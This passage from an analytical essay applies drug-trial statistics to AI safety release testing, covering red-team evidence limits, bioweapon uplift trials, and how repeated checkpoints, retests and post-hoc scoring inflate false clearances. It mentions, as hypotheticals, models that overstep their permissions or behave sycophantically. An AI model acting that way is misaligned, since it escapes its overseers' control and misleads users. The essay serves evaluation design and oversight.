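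The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document for drug companies, applied this to the risk of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. It used the risk ratio, which is the risk on the drug divided by the risk on the comparison treatment, so that 1 means no difference. Companies had to calculate a 95% confidence interval for it, a range produced by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The upper end of the range determined what came next:

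- at 1.8 or above, the company needed more data, if necessary from a large additional safety trial, before applying for approval;
- between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug if its benefits justified the risks, but the company would generally have to run a trial afterwards to get the upper bound below 1.3;
- below 1.3, the company would generally not need a further trial.

A tighter limit requires a company to observe more heart attacks and other events. By the usual approximation for two equal groups, the number needed is 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *m*)², where *m* is the limit. This gives a drug that does not change the risk a 90% chance of passing. A limit of 1.8 requires about 122 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires about 611. With two limits, the FDA could let a drug onto the market after the smaller number of events and collect the rest of the data while patients were using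 it.

The FDA also warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. With an upper bound just under 1.8, the lower bound would be about 1.25, so the whole interval would lie above 1. The company would have shown that its drug raises the risk, though by less than the limit. The FDA evidently did not want companies to apply the margin so literally that any increase below it counted as acceptable.

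By 2016, companies had completed or begun seventeen large trials under the guidance, with more than 140,000 participants (Smith, Goldfine and Hiatt, 2016, *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes*). None of the trials that the FDA later reviewed found a higher risk of events caused by blocked blood flow, and some found a lower one. Those results led the agency to approve drugs such as Jardiance and Victoza for reducing deaths from heart disease, according to the regulatory affairs organisation RAPS.

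In its draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the FDA withdrew the limits and asked instead for a minimum amount of exposure to the drug. Companies should supply at least 4,000 patient-years of data on the drug from their late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have kidney or heart disease. The FDA may still ask a company to rule out a particular degree of risk if there is a specific reason for concern.

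The newer approach is closer to presuming safety, but the minimum exposure stops a company from passing a drug after very little testing. AI developers could adopt a similar minimum for tests that presume safety. Dropping the proof of safety altogether would be harder for them to justify. The FDA relaxed its rule after years of large trials with good results, and no comparable record exists for dangerous abilities in AI models, which also change much more from one product to the next.

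Equivalence testing has also been used in AI safety research. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that break up a task or have the model work through it in steps. He set the equivalence margin at 2 percentage points in advance. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, a drop that was statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent. The third lowered it by 7.3 points.

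The averages hid large differences between models. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras also found that changing otherwise identical questions from multiple choice to open-ended shifted most scores by about 5 to 20 points. A 2-point margin is therefore only useful if the developer also keeps the question format the same and tests the model in the set-up that customers will use.

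### How many clean trials a rare harm needs

Suppose a model causes harm in a proportion *p* of trials, independently each time. It avoids harm in one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and in *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, the developer needs

(1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05, or *n* > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 1%, that is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so the developer needs 299 clean trials. For small *p*, the number of trials needed is close to 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three, so a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials.

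The developer can allow one failure if it runs more trials. With 473 trials and one failure allowed, a model that fails 1% of the time still passes just under 5% of the time. A model that fails only 0.1% of the time passes 92% of the time, compared with 74% when the developer requires 299 or 300 trials with no failures.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs uses the same arithmetic to work out which claims a safety benchmark can support. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how far a result should change someone's mind. This ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result.

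In Kaur's main example, the dangerous model has twice the harm rate of the acceptable one. Suppose the rates are 1% and 0.5%, and a model produces no harm on 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark. The dangerous model would do this 0.54% of the time and the acceptable one 7.4% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 0.073. Someone who began with even odds should now put them at about 14 to 1 that the model is acceptable. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and even odds improve only to 1.3 to 1. The same perfect score is therefore much weaker evidence when the harm is rare.

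The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean trials needed. The last three columns again compare a model at the stated rate with one at half that rate.

| Harm rate | False pass below 5% | Odds of danger halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
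| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column applies depends on how bad it is to release a dangerous model compared with delaying an acceptable one. If it is 100 times as bad, and the odds that the model is dangerous start out even, the developer should release it only after evidence has cut those odds by a factor of 100. A developer that already has good reason to think the model is safe needs less evidence.

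Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a perfect score on that many trials would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence. But halving the odds is a weak standard for a catastrophe. To cut them a hundredfold with the same number of trials, the harm rate would have to be at least about 9 in 100,000, by the same formula.

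The limit depends on the assumed budget, and a developer who could automate a million independent trials would lower it tenfold. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate of help with biological weapons, or of any other specific danger, falls below the limit, because nobody has measured those rates well. But rates this low can matter, since a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100,000 risky requests will give about ten harmful answers per million such requests.

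When the harm is rare, a failure is much more informative than a clean result. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, one harmful answer in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, while a clean result leaves them almost unchanged. Kaur calculates that a clean result becomes the more informative of the two for harms more common than about 1.3 in 1,000, and that at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also counts in the model's favour.

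Kaur also estimated the power of eight published test suites to detect that one model has half the harm rate of another, when the worse model causes harm 1% of the time. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100. AdvBench had 22.6%. A developer that wants 80% power needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. Showing that a single model's harm rate is below 1% is easier, and seven of the eight suites are large enough for that. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison between suites is loose, because XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

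### What counts as a trial

All these numbers hold only if the trials are approximately independent. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 prompts are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and a model with a 1% harm rate would pass roughly 41% of the time. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but any positive correlation makes false passes more likely.

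Developers rarely publish enough to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2's model card, in which Anthropic reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic collected five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the rate per answer, which is the rate that matters for a release because users receive individual answers.

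The prompts also have to resemble what the model will face after release. If they don't, even a perfect score puts no upper bound on the harm in actual use, however many prompts are tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the requests. But those requests came mostly from ordinary users. Attackers may write prompts much more like the ones in the benchmarks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

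Testing with skilled attackers can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of experts would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. Achieving the same reduction with fixed prompts would take roughly 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would also break the acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure would be much weaker evidence. To measure the 90% rate, the developer has to try the team on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a check. The developer must also count the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains hundreds of prompts, because the experts choose each prompt based on earlier answers.

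### Trials with people

A harmful answer matters mainly if it helps someone do harm. Human uplift trials measure that help directly by comparing people given access to a model with people who have only the internet or other ordinary tools.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that its members' frameworks shared the threshold that a model must not significantly help people with limited expertise to make biological weapons. None of them defined "significant" precisely. The companies also measured this help against different baselines. In May 2025, Anthropic compared the model with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time. As public tools improve, a model looks less helpful against a current baseline than against a fixed one, even if its users can do the same harm.

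*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, and received no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

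The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, expecting success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because there were fewer successes than expected, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. A developer who presumed safety could report that AI made no significant difference, but these data would not be enough to prove that the ratio was below 1.8, as a diabetes drug company once had to do.

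Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and more people in the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They caution against treating the trial as a worst case, partly because newer models and more practised users may do better.

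On computer-based tasks, the effect was much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did even better, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

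The two trials used models of about the same generation, but their ranges for the improvement do not overlap. One trial tested answering questions about laboratory procedures, while Hong and colleagues' tested carrying them out, which is much harder. Real weapons require laboratory work, which is a reason to give Hong and colleagues' result more weight, but it is also less precise. A developer could make the same models look alarming or nearly harmless by reporting only one of the trials.

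Few developers had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and found only one trial, at Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that trials this small are unsuited to safety decisions. Researchers usually worry most about claiming an effect that doesn't exist, but when testing for safety, missing a real effect is worse. The paper proposes choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern and recruiting enough people for at least 95% power to detect it. If the trial finds no effect, researchers should run an equivalence test before claiming the model is safe.

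If a trial has 95% power, it matters much less whether the developer starts by presuming the model safe or dangerous. The trial would miss a model with the uplift of concern only 5% of the time, which is the same protection as presuming danger and testing at the 5% level. But such trials have to be large. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, a trial needs about 440 people per group, by the usual formula, to detect a doubling with 95% power using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

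*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a much stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which would raise the number to about 720 per group. This makes sense for a company claiming that its product helps people work, but in a safety trial of a fixed size, it would make a dangerous effect harder to detect.

The amount of uplift that counts as a concern also has to be chosen carefully. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold improvement as an example. If people without AI already score 25% on a test, a perfect score with AI is only a fourfold improvement, so no model could reach that threshold.

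### When a developer cannot rule out danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included stronger security against theft of the model's weights and classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The relevant threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

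Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether the model had reached this threshold. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that the protections were necessary. It had also planned to introduce them early so it could improve them before it definitely needed them.

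The uplift trial shows why the evidence was hard to interpret. *Claude 4*, an online primer on the model, reports that people with only the internet scored 25% on average and people using Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take 13 points. That 2.53-fold improvement was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, so the model would have passed on a simple comparison. Anthropic instead judged the result "sufficiently close" to the limit to be a concern. That was reasonable for such small groups. Even if the 13 points are only the spread between individual participants, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the ratio is above 3.5.

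"Cannot rule out" therefore means that the developer presumed the model was dangerous and the evidence was too weak to overturn that presumption, not that the model was found to be dangerous. Under the either/or rule, the developer then has to pass the model on its safeguards. Anthropic was able to do this with moderate drawbacks, which it described as some extra computing and some wrongly blocked requests. It also reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI reached a "cannot rule out" finding about its model Astra in 2026.

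Before Anthropic could release Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had to establish that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. If it had been unable to rule that out either, and had no ASL-4 protections ready, its policy would have required it to hold the model back. How often a developer can presume danger and still release its models depends a good deal on whether it has adequate safeguards ready.

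### The weakest test

Suppose a developer has three criteria and sets the margin for each at 1 harmful result in 1,000 trials. It runs 2,995 independent trials for help with biological weapons, 2,995 for help with cyberattacks and 520 for unauthorised action, and it requires that none of them produce a harmful result. A model that is exactly at the margin on one criterion and harmless on the other two passes 5% of the time if that criterion is biological weapons, but 59% of the time if it is unauthorised action.

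Only a better test of unauthorised action would lower that 59%. More trials on biology or hacking would not, because the model already meets those criteria. An all-must-pass rule is therefore only as strong as its weakest test, and a developer that presumes a model safe on even one criterion can weaken the whole rule by testing that criterion lightly.

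## Why requiring every test limits false clearances, and where multiplicity returns

A longer list of criteria doesn't make an all-must-pass rule more likely to release an unfit model, provided every test is equally strict. Running more tests does raise the chance that at least one gives a false finding, a problem statisticians call multiplicity. But under this rule, an unfit model is released only if it passes by luck the very test it should fail.

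### The intersection-union test

The statistical name for the procedure is the intersection-union test. It has three steps:

1. State the joint null hypothesis, which is that the model fails to meet at least one criterion.
2. Test each criterion separately. The null hypothesis of each test is that the model does not meet that criterion, and each test has the same significance level, α.
3. Reject the joint null hypothesis, and release the model, only if the model passes every test.

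The proof that this keeps false clearances at or below α is short. Suppose the model is unfit. Then there is some criterion, number *k*, that it does not meet. To be released, it must pass all the tests, and so it must pass test *k*. The chance of passing all of them cannot be higher than the chance of passing that one:

P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes test *k*) ≤ α.

The proof holds for any number of criteria, whether or not the tests' errors are independent. The method is called an intersection-union test because the joint null hypothesis is a union (the model fails criterion 1, or criterion 2, and so on), and the results that lead to release are an intersection (it passes test 1, and test 2, and so on). *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (Saikali and Berger, 1998) traces the method to papers by Gleser in 1973 and Berger in 1982, and gives the example of a product that has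 to meet several standards of efficacy and safety.

If the tests have different levels, the bound is the largest level, which is why one lightly tested criterion weakened the whole rule in the earlier example.

### The worst case

The chance of a false clearance reaches α only when the model fails one criterion and easily meets all the others. If a developer tests three criteria, each at the 5% level, and the tests' errors are independent, the chance of a false clearance depends heavily on how the model falls short.

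| True state of the model | Chance that it passes all three tests |
|---|---|
| At the margin on one criterion, certain to pass the other two tests | 5% |
| At the margin on one criterion, 74% likely to pass each of the other two tests | 2.7% |
| At the margin on two criteria, certain to pass the third test | 0.25% |
| At the margin on all three criteria | 0.0125% |

Offen and colleagues find the same pattern for drugs. With two co-primary endpoints each tested at the 2.5% level, the error rate is exactly 2.5% when the drug has no effect on one endpoint and an unlimited effect on the other.

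In an equivalence test for a generic drug, a company has to meet two criteria by showing that the body absorbs neither much less nor much more of it than of the original. A drug right at the upper limit is far from the lower one, so with precise measurements it passes the lower test almost every time, and the rate of false clearance comes close to its maximum. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger explains that this maximum is exactly 5% for the standard version of the test, but that the rate falls towards zero as the measurements get noisier. Very noisy data almost never show that a drug is within both limits, even when it is, so a very low rate of false clearance can simply mean that the test passes almost nothing.

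### When one success is enough

When passing any one test is enough, each extra test gives a useless drug another opportunity to pass by chance. The FDA calculates this risk for a drug with no effect on any endpoint, when each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. With *n* independent endpoints, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.975ⁿ, which is about 5% for two endpoints, 7% for three and 22% for ten. Correlation between the endpoints usually makes the increase smaller.

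The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. A company with three such endpoints would test each at about 0.83%. The FDA requires no correction for co-primary endpoints, because only one combination of results leads to approval. Offen and colleagues call this "reverse multiplicity", since the extra endpoints make it harder for a good drug to succeed rather than easier for a bad one.

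### The dispute over a looser standard

An all-must-pass rule very rarely approves drugs that do nothing, so perhaps each test could be more lenient. The economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich suggested this to the FDA in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”* (2022). Their example has two independent tests, each at 2.5%. A drug with neither effect passes both only 0.0625% of the time (0.025 × 0.025), a fortieth of the error the FDA accepts for a single endpoint. If the FDA tested each endpoint at 15.8% instead, the joint error would be 2.5% (0.158 × 0.158), and effective drugs would fail much less often. They add that the right adjustment depends on how closely the tests are related.

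The FDA had already refused much smaller increases, such as testing each endpoint at 6% or 7% where the target is 5%. It reasons that when it considers every feature of the disease critical, a looser level could undermine its ability to interpret the drug's effect on each one. Niehaus and colleagues concede this if the aim is to be sure of each effect separately, but they think the aim should be to limit mistaken approvals.

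But the looser standard doesn't limit mistaken approvals either, unless the only bad drugs are those with no effect at all. Suppose a drug has one real effect, large enough that the trial is sure to detect it, and lacks the other. It then needs only one false success, which happens 15.8% of the time at the looser level. If the real effect is more modest, so that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it at the 2.5% level, the strict rule approves the drug 2% of the time and the looser rule about 15%. Co-primary endpoints are meant to stop this kind of drug, such as a migraine treatment that relieves only pain.

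Offen and colleagues, writing on behalf of the drug industry, consider the worst case unrealistic for many drugs, because a treatment seldom has a huge effect on one symptom and none on another. As a compromise, one of their methods controls an average of the error over several situations, including the worst cases and the case of no effect at all. This raises the level for each test from 2.5% to 3.6% with two uncorrelated endpoints and to 8.2% with four, and the worst-case error rises to the same figures.

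Another of their methods keeps the limit at 2.5% but ignores drugs with implausibly large effects on the other endpoint. It gains almost nothing in trials with more than 50 patients per group, because even a plausible effect is so likely to show up that these trials are already close to the worst case.

At a 2004 workshop between industry and the FDA, participants worried that companies might add endpoints to earn a looser level. Offen and colleagues reply that regulators could refuse any adjustment for endpoints that a company adds voluntarily. That safeguard would be harder to apply in AI, because developers write their own lists of criteria. A developer using the averaging method could make its test of a difficult criterion more lenient by adding two criteria that its model was certain to meet.

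The worst case is also more plausible for AI models than for drugs. A good classifier may make a model nearly certain to pass its tests on biological weapons and cyberattacks while doing nothing to stop it from overstepping its permissions. Developers therefore have more reason than drug companies to keep each test at the full standard.

Saikali and Berger show that a different test can have more power without exceeding the limit, but it can, oddly, accept a product when both p-values are close to 0.5. For two independent tests at the 5% level, one of their procedures divides the p-values up to 0.5 into ten bands, each 0.05 wide, and accepts the product if both p-values fall in the same band. If the product is exactly at the margin on one criterion, its p-value there is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that it falls in the same band as the other p-value is therefore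 at most 5%, which keeps the procedure within the limit.

This procedure accepts a product with p-values of 0.32 and 0.34, which is very weak evidence on both criteria, and rejects one with 0.01 and 0.32. A developer could get a rejected model accepted by making its results on one criterion worse. Offen and colleagues reject another test for drugs because it has the same defect. Saikali and Berger report that, in the setting they study, the ordinary rule is the most powerful one at its error level among rules under which a better result never turns acceptance into rejection. This is a strong argument for keeping the rule and gaining power in other ways, such as larger samples.

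### Alarms instead of proofs

The proof assumes that the null hypothesis of each test is that the model is dangerous. If a developer instead presumes safety and releases the model unless a test raises an alarm, multiplicity increases the chance of holding back a safe model, because any one alarm stops the release. With five independent tests that each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, the developer will hold back a safe model 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

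A statistician would usually correct for the number of tests. With five tests, a Bonferroni correction lets each one raise a false alarm only 1% of the time, which lowers the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%. But each test then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so it misses more real dangers. If the test statistic is normally distributed, a test that catches a danger 80% of the time at the 5% level catches it only 56% of the time at the 1% level. With 20 tests, each at the 0.25% level, it catches the danger 37% of the time. Adding tests for manipulation and fraud would therefore make the developer more likely to miss that a model helps with biological weapons.

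Corrections of this kind are standard practice in research. Gringras used one when he tested whether each of three scaffolds changed safety scores, and it raised the p-value for one small drop from 0.009 to 0.017. That drop remained statistically significant, but a slightly weaker one might not have. The correction protects a paper's readers from a false report of harm, but in a release decision that presumes safety, it protects the developer from delay at the expense of people the model might harm. A developer that cannot tolerate so many false alarms could run larger tests, which reduce both kinds of error, or follow up each alarm with a second test on fresh tasks.

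### Several chances at one decision

Even when every test presumes the model is dangerous, the proof applies only when a single model takes each test once and the scoring method is fixed beforehand. The FDA warns that multiplicity can return within a single endpoint if a company analyses several doses, time points or patient groups and relies on whichever shows a benefit. AI developers have similar opportunities, several of which arise routinely when building a model.

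During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints. If it tests them one after another and releases the first that passes, each checkpoint must still pass every test, but any one checkpoint is enough for a release. The table assumes that every checkpoint is exactly at the 1% margin on one criterion and certain to meet the others, and that the developer uses new tasks for each checkpoint. The last column uses a Bonferroni correction for the number of checkpoints.

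| Unfit checkpoints tested | Chance that at least one passes at the 5% level | Clean tasks each must complete to keep that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 |
| 5 | 23% | 459 |
| 10 | 40% | 528 |
| 20 | 64% | 597 |
| 100 | 99% | 757 |

Correcting for multiple checkpoints takes relatively few extra tasks. A developer with 100 checkpoints needs only about two and a half times as many tasks per checkpoint as a developer with one, because each additional clean task required multiplies an unfit model's chance of passing by 0.99. The developer must set the number of checkpoints in advance. A simpler method is to use one set of tests to choose a checkpoint and a separate, unseen set to decide whether to release it. The final test then needs no correction, as long as the developer doesn't go back for another checkpoint when the first choice fails.

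But the natural response to a failed safety test is to patch the model and test it again. If the patch works, passing the retest is not a false clearance, but if it does nothing, the model gets another 5% chance of passing. Rerunning a failed test because the failure looked like a fluke has the same effect. One rerun raises the chance of a false clearance from 5% to almost 10%.

Reusing the same tasks for a second attempt is worse. A model that oversteps its permissions in 1% of tasks will do so about three times in 300. The developer could train it not to repeat those mistakes and get a perfect score on the second attempt, even if the model still oversteps in nearly 1% of all other tasks. Adjusting the significance level cannot fix this, because the second test no longer measures what the model does on tasks it has not seen.

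A developer that uses new tasks for each attempt can divide a 5% error limit among its attempts. For example, it could allow 2.5% on the first, 1.25% on the second, 0.625% on the third, and so on, and the total would never exceed 5% however often it tried. At the 1% margin, this takes 368 clean tasks on the first attempt, 437 on the second and 505 on the third. Each further attempt needs about 69 more tasks than the one before. The developer has to count every attempt, including any it abandoned halfway.

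It isn't always obvious which attempts to group together. Niehaus and colleagues point out that the FDA is practically certain to make at least one false finding across all the drugs it ever considers. If it tried to keep the chance of even one such error below 5%, it would hardly approve anything. They suggest starting from the decision that each test informs. For example, approving a drug for men and approving it for women are two decisions, and each needs its own evidence. Showing that the drug helps men does not justify approving it for women, and women should not have to wait for that result.

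By the same reasoning, a developer need not correct this year's release tests for those it ran on last year's release. Releasing a model to a few trusted companies and releasing it to the public are also separate decisions, possibly with different margins. But if the developer will choose one of ten checkpoints to release, it has ten chances to clear a model within a single decision, and it should count them together.

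### Choosing the score afterwards

A developer can also give an unfit model extra chances to pass without retesting it, by scoring the same answers in several ways. Suppose an unfit model has a 5% chance of passing under each of three defensible scoring methods. If the methods' errors were independent, the model would pass under at least one of them 14% of the time. In practice the methods will share many errors, which lowers that figure. But they may also have different biases, in which case the choice of method alone can determine whether the model passes.

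Such differences can be large. In Gringras's study, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided sycophantic answers on 42.1% of a set of multiple-choice questions and on 75.0% of the same questions in open-ended form. Under a hypothetical pass mark of 60%, a developer could pass or fail the model by choosing the format. Of the five models tested, GPT-5.2 scored highest in one format and Opus in the other. The two formats also used different scoring methods, which may explain part of the gap.

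Gringras preregistered his main study, publicly filing his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. He planned to use another AI model as the judge for a benchmark on refusals, but an earlier version of the paper instead used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. He compared the two methods on five exploratory findings and found that the phrase-matching program would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. With the AI judge, an apparent 14.2-point softening of the model DeepSeek V3.2 on borderline requests became a change of 3.6 points in the opposite direction, and the rate at which models seemed to leak information while working on parts of a task fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

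The phrase-matching program tended to misclassify long-winded reasoning as partial compliance. Its agreement with the AI judge was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second AI judge's agreement with the first was 0.86 on a sample of the answers. This is a good reason to prefer the judge to the program, although two AI models can make the same mistakes.

Gringras's preregistered plan lists 29 choices that an analyst could make differently, which would allow more than 500 million analyses even with only two options for each. He ran 18 versions of the main analysis, varying the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of answers that the software could not read. The scaffold with the large effect significantly lowered safety in all 18, and the two with small effects did so in 15 and 12. In a broader set of 384 analyses, one of the two scaffolds with small effects significantly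 *improved* safety in 74% of the analyses that the paper reports for it. Flexible analysis is therefore most dangerous when a model is close to the margin, which is also when a developer is most tempted to look for another way to score it.

Gringras departed from his preregistered plan in several ways. He changed his main statistical model, added a sixth AI model and set the wrong limit on answer length. The questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be about facts, such as how AI models work, so he registered a replacement set. But he published a list of the changes, so readers can judge whether any of them favoured a particular result. The FDA is stricter with drug trials, and tells companies not to change the analysis plan once they know which patients received the drug.

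AI developers could write such a plan shortly before each release, so they could still update their tests between models. The plan would name the checkpoint, the tasks, the scoring method, the margin and the number of attempts allowed. If a developer cannot decide between two scoring methods, it can require the model to pass under both. As long as one of the methods gives a valid test at the 5% level, the intersection-union proof still holds, though good models will fail more often.

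A plan does not protect against faulty software. In a side experiment, Gringras found a 48-point gap in factual accuracy between two commercial tools for building AI agents. The scoring program had been reading the pronoun "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that..." as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and fixing this cut the gap to 15 points. The program had also left the answer options out of the questions on a test of social bias, so models never chose "unknown", which looked like a serious failing. Running the analysis in many different ways had not exposed the first error. He found both by reading the exact prompts and answers.

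## How many good candidates the rule rejects, and what can be done about it

A test with 90% power passes nine good models out of ten. If a developer requires a model to pass five such tests, and the tests' errors are independent, a good model has a 59% chance of passing all five (0.9⁵). The developer would therefore hold back about 41% of good models.

### Joint power

Joint power, also called conjunctive power, is the chance that a candidate that truly meets every criterion passes every test. If the tests' errors are independent among good candidates, it is the product of the separate powers:

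joint power = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

For five tests to have a joint power of 80%, each needs a power of about 95.6%. For 90%, each needs 97.9%.

Correlation between the tests raises joint power because they tend to fail the same good candidates. Suppose each of five tests fails 10 good models out of 100. If each test fails a different 10, the developer holds back 50 models, but if all five fail the same 10, it holds back only 10. Five tests with 90% power each therefore have a joint power between 50% and 90%, whatever the correlation. In general, joint power cannot be higher than the power of the weakest test or lower than 1 minus the sum of the rates at which the tests fail good models.

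To calculate the values in between, statisticians usually assume that the results are normally distributed and split each one into a part that all the tests share and a part of its own. If every pair of results has correlation ρ and every test has the same power, joint power is the average, over a standard normal variable *T*, of

Φ((*z* + √ρ *T*) / √(1 − ρ))ᵏ.

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, and *z* is the value at which Φ(*z*) equals the power of one test (1.28 for 90%). For five tests with 90% power each, the joint power is 71% when the correlation is 0.5 and 79% when it is 0.8.

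A developer seldom knows these correlations, but not knowing them matters less if each test has high power. If five tests each have 96% power, their joint power is at least 80%, however their errors are related.

One test with low power can make a good candidate likely to fail the whole set. Sørensen, Blanche and colleagues (2026) plan a heart trial in *A non-parametric approach for estimating the correlation between log-rank test statistics*, using results from SELECT, a large trial of the drug semaglutide. Their four endpoints have separate powers of 90%, 90%, 82% and 43%. The joint power would be 29% if the tests were independent, and at most 43% even if they were perfectly correlated.

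A criterion that a candidate meets easily adds little to its chance of being rejected. In the earlier test of 300 tasks, a model that oversteps its permissions once in 1,000 tasks passes 74% of the time, and it would pass all of five such criteria only 22% of the time. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks passes each test 97% of the time and all five 86% of the time. The good models that the rule rejects are mainly those fairly close to the margin on several criteria at once.

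### What the drug industry's team calculated

In November 2003, the trade association Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America set up a team, chaired by Walter Offen of Eli Lilly, to study co-primary endpoints. Regulators were by then requiring two co-primary endpoints for asthma and male-pattern baldness, three or more for acne and glaucoma, and often ten or more measures of immune response for vaccines. The team believed that many researchers had not noticed how these requirements affected their chances of success.

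Offen and colleagues started from a trial that tests each endpoint at the one-sided 2.5% level with 80% power. The table gives the joint power and, in brackets, how many more patients the trial needs to raise it to 80%.

| Endpoints | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% (+31%) | 66% (+29%) | 69% (+25%) | 73% (+17%) |
| 3 | 51% (+49%) | 55% (+46%) | 61% (+39%) | 69% (+27%) |
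| 4 | 41% (+62%) | 47% (+58%) | 56% (+48%) | 66% (+32%) |
| 9 | 13% (+96%) | 25% (+91%) | 40% (+74%) | 58% (+48%) |

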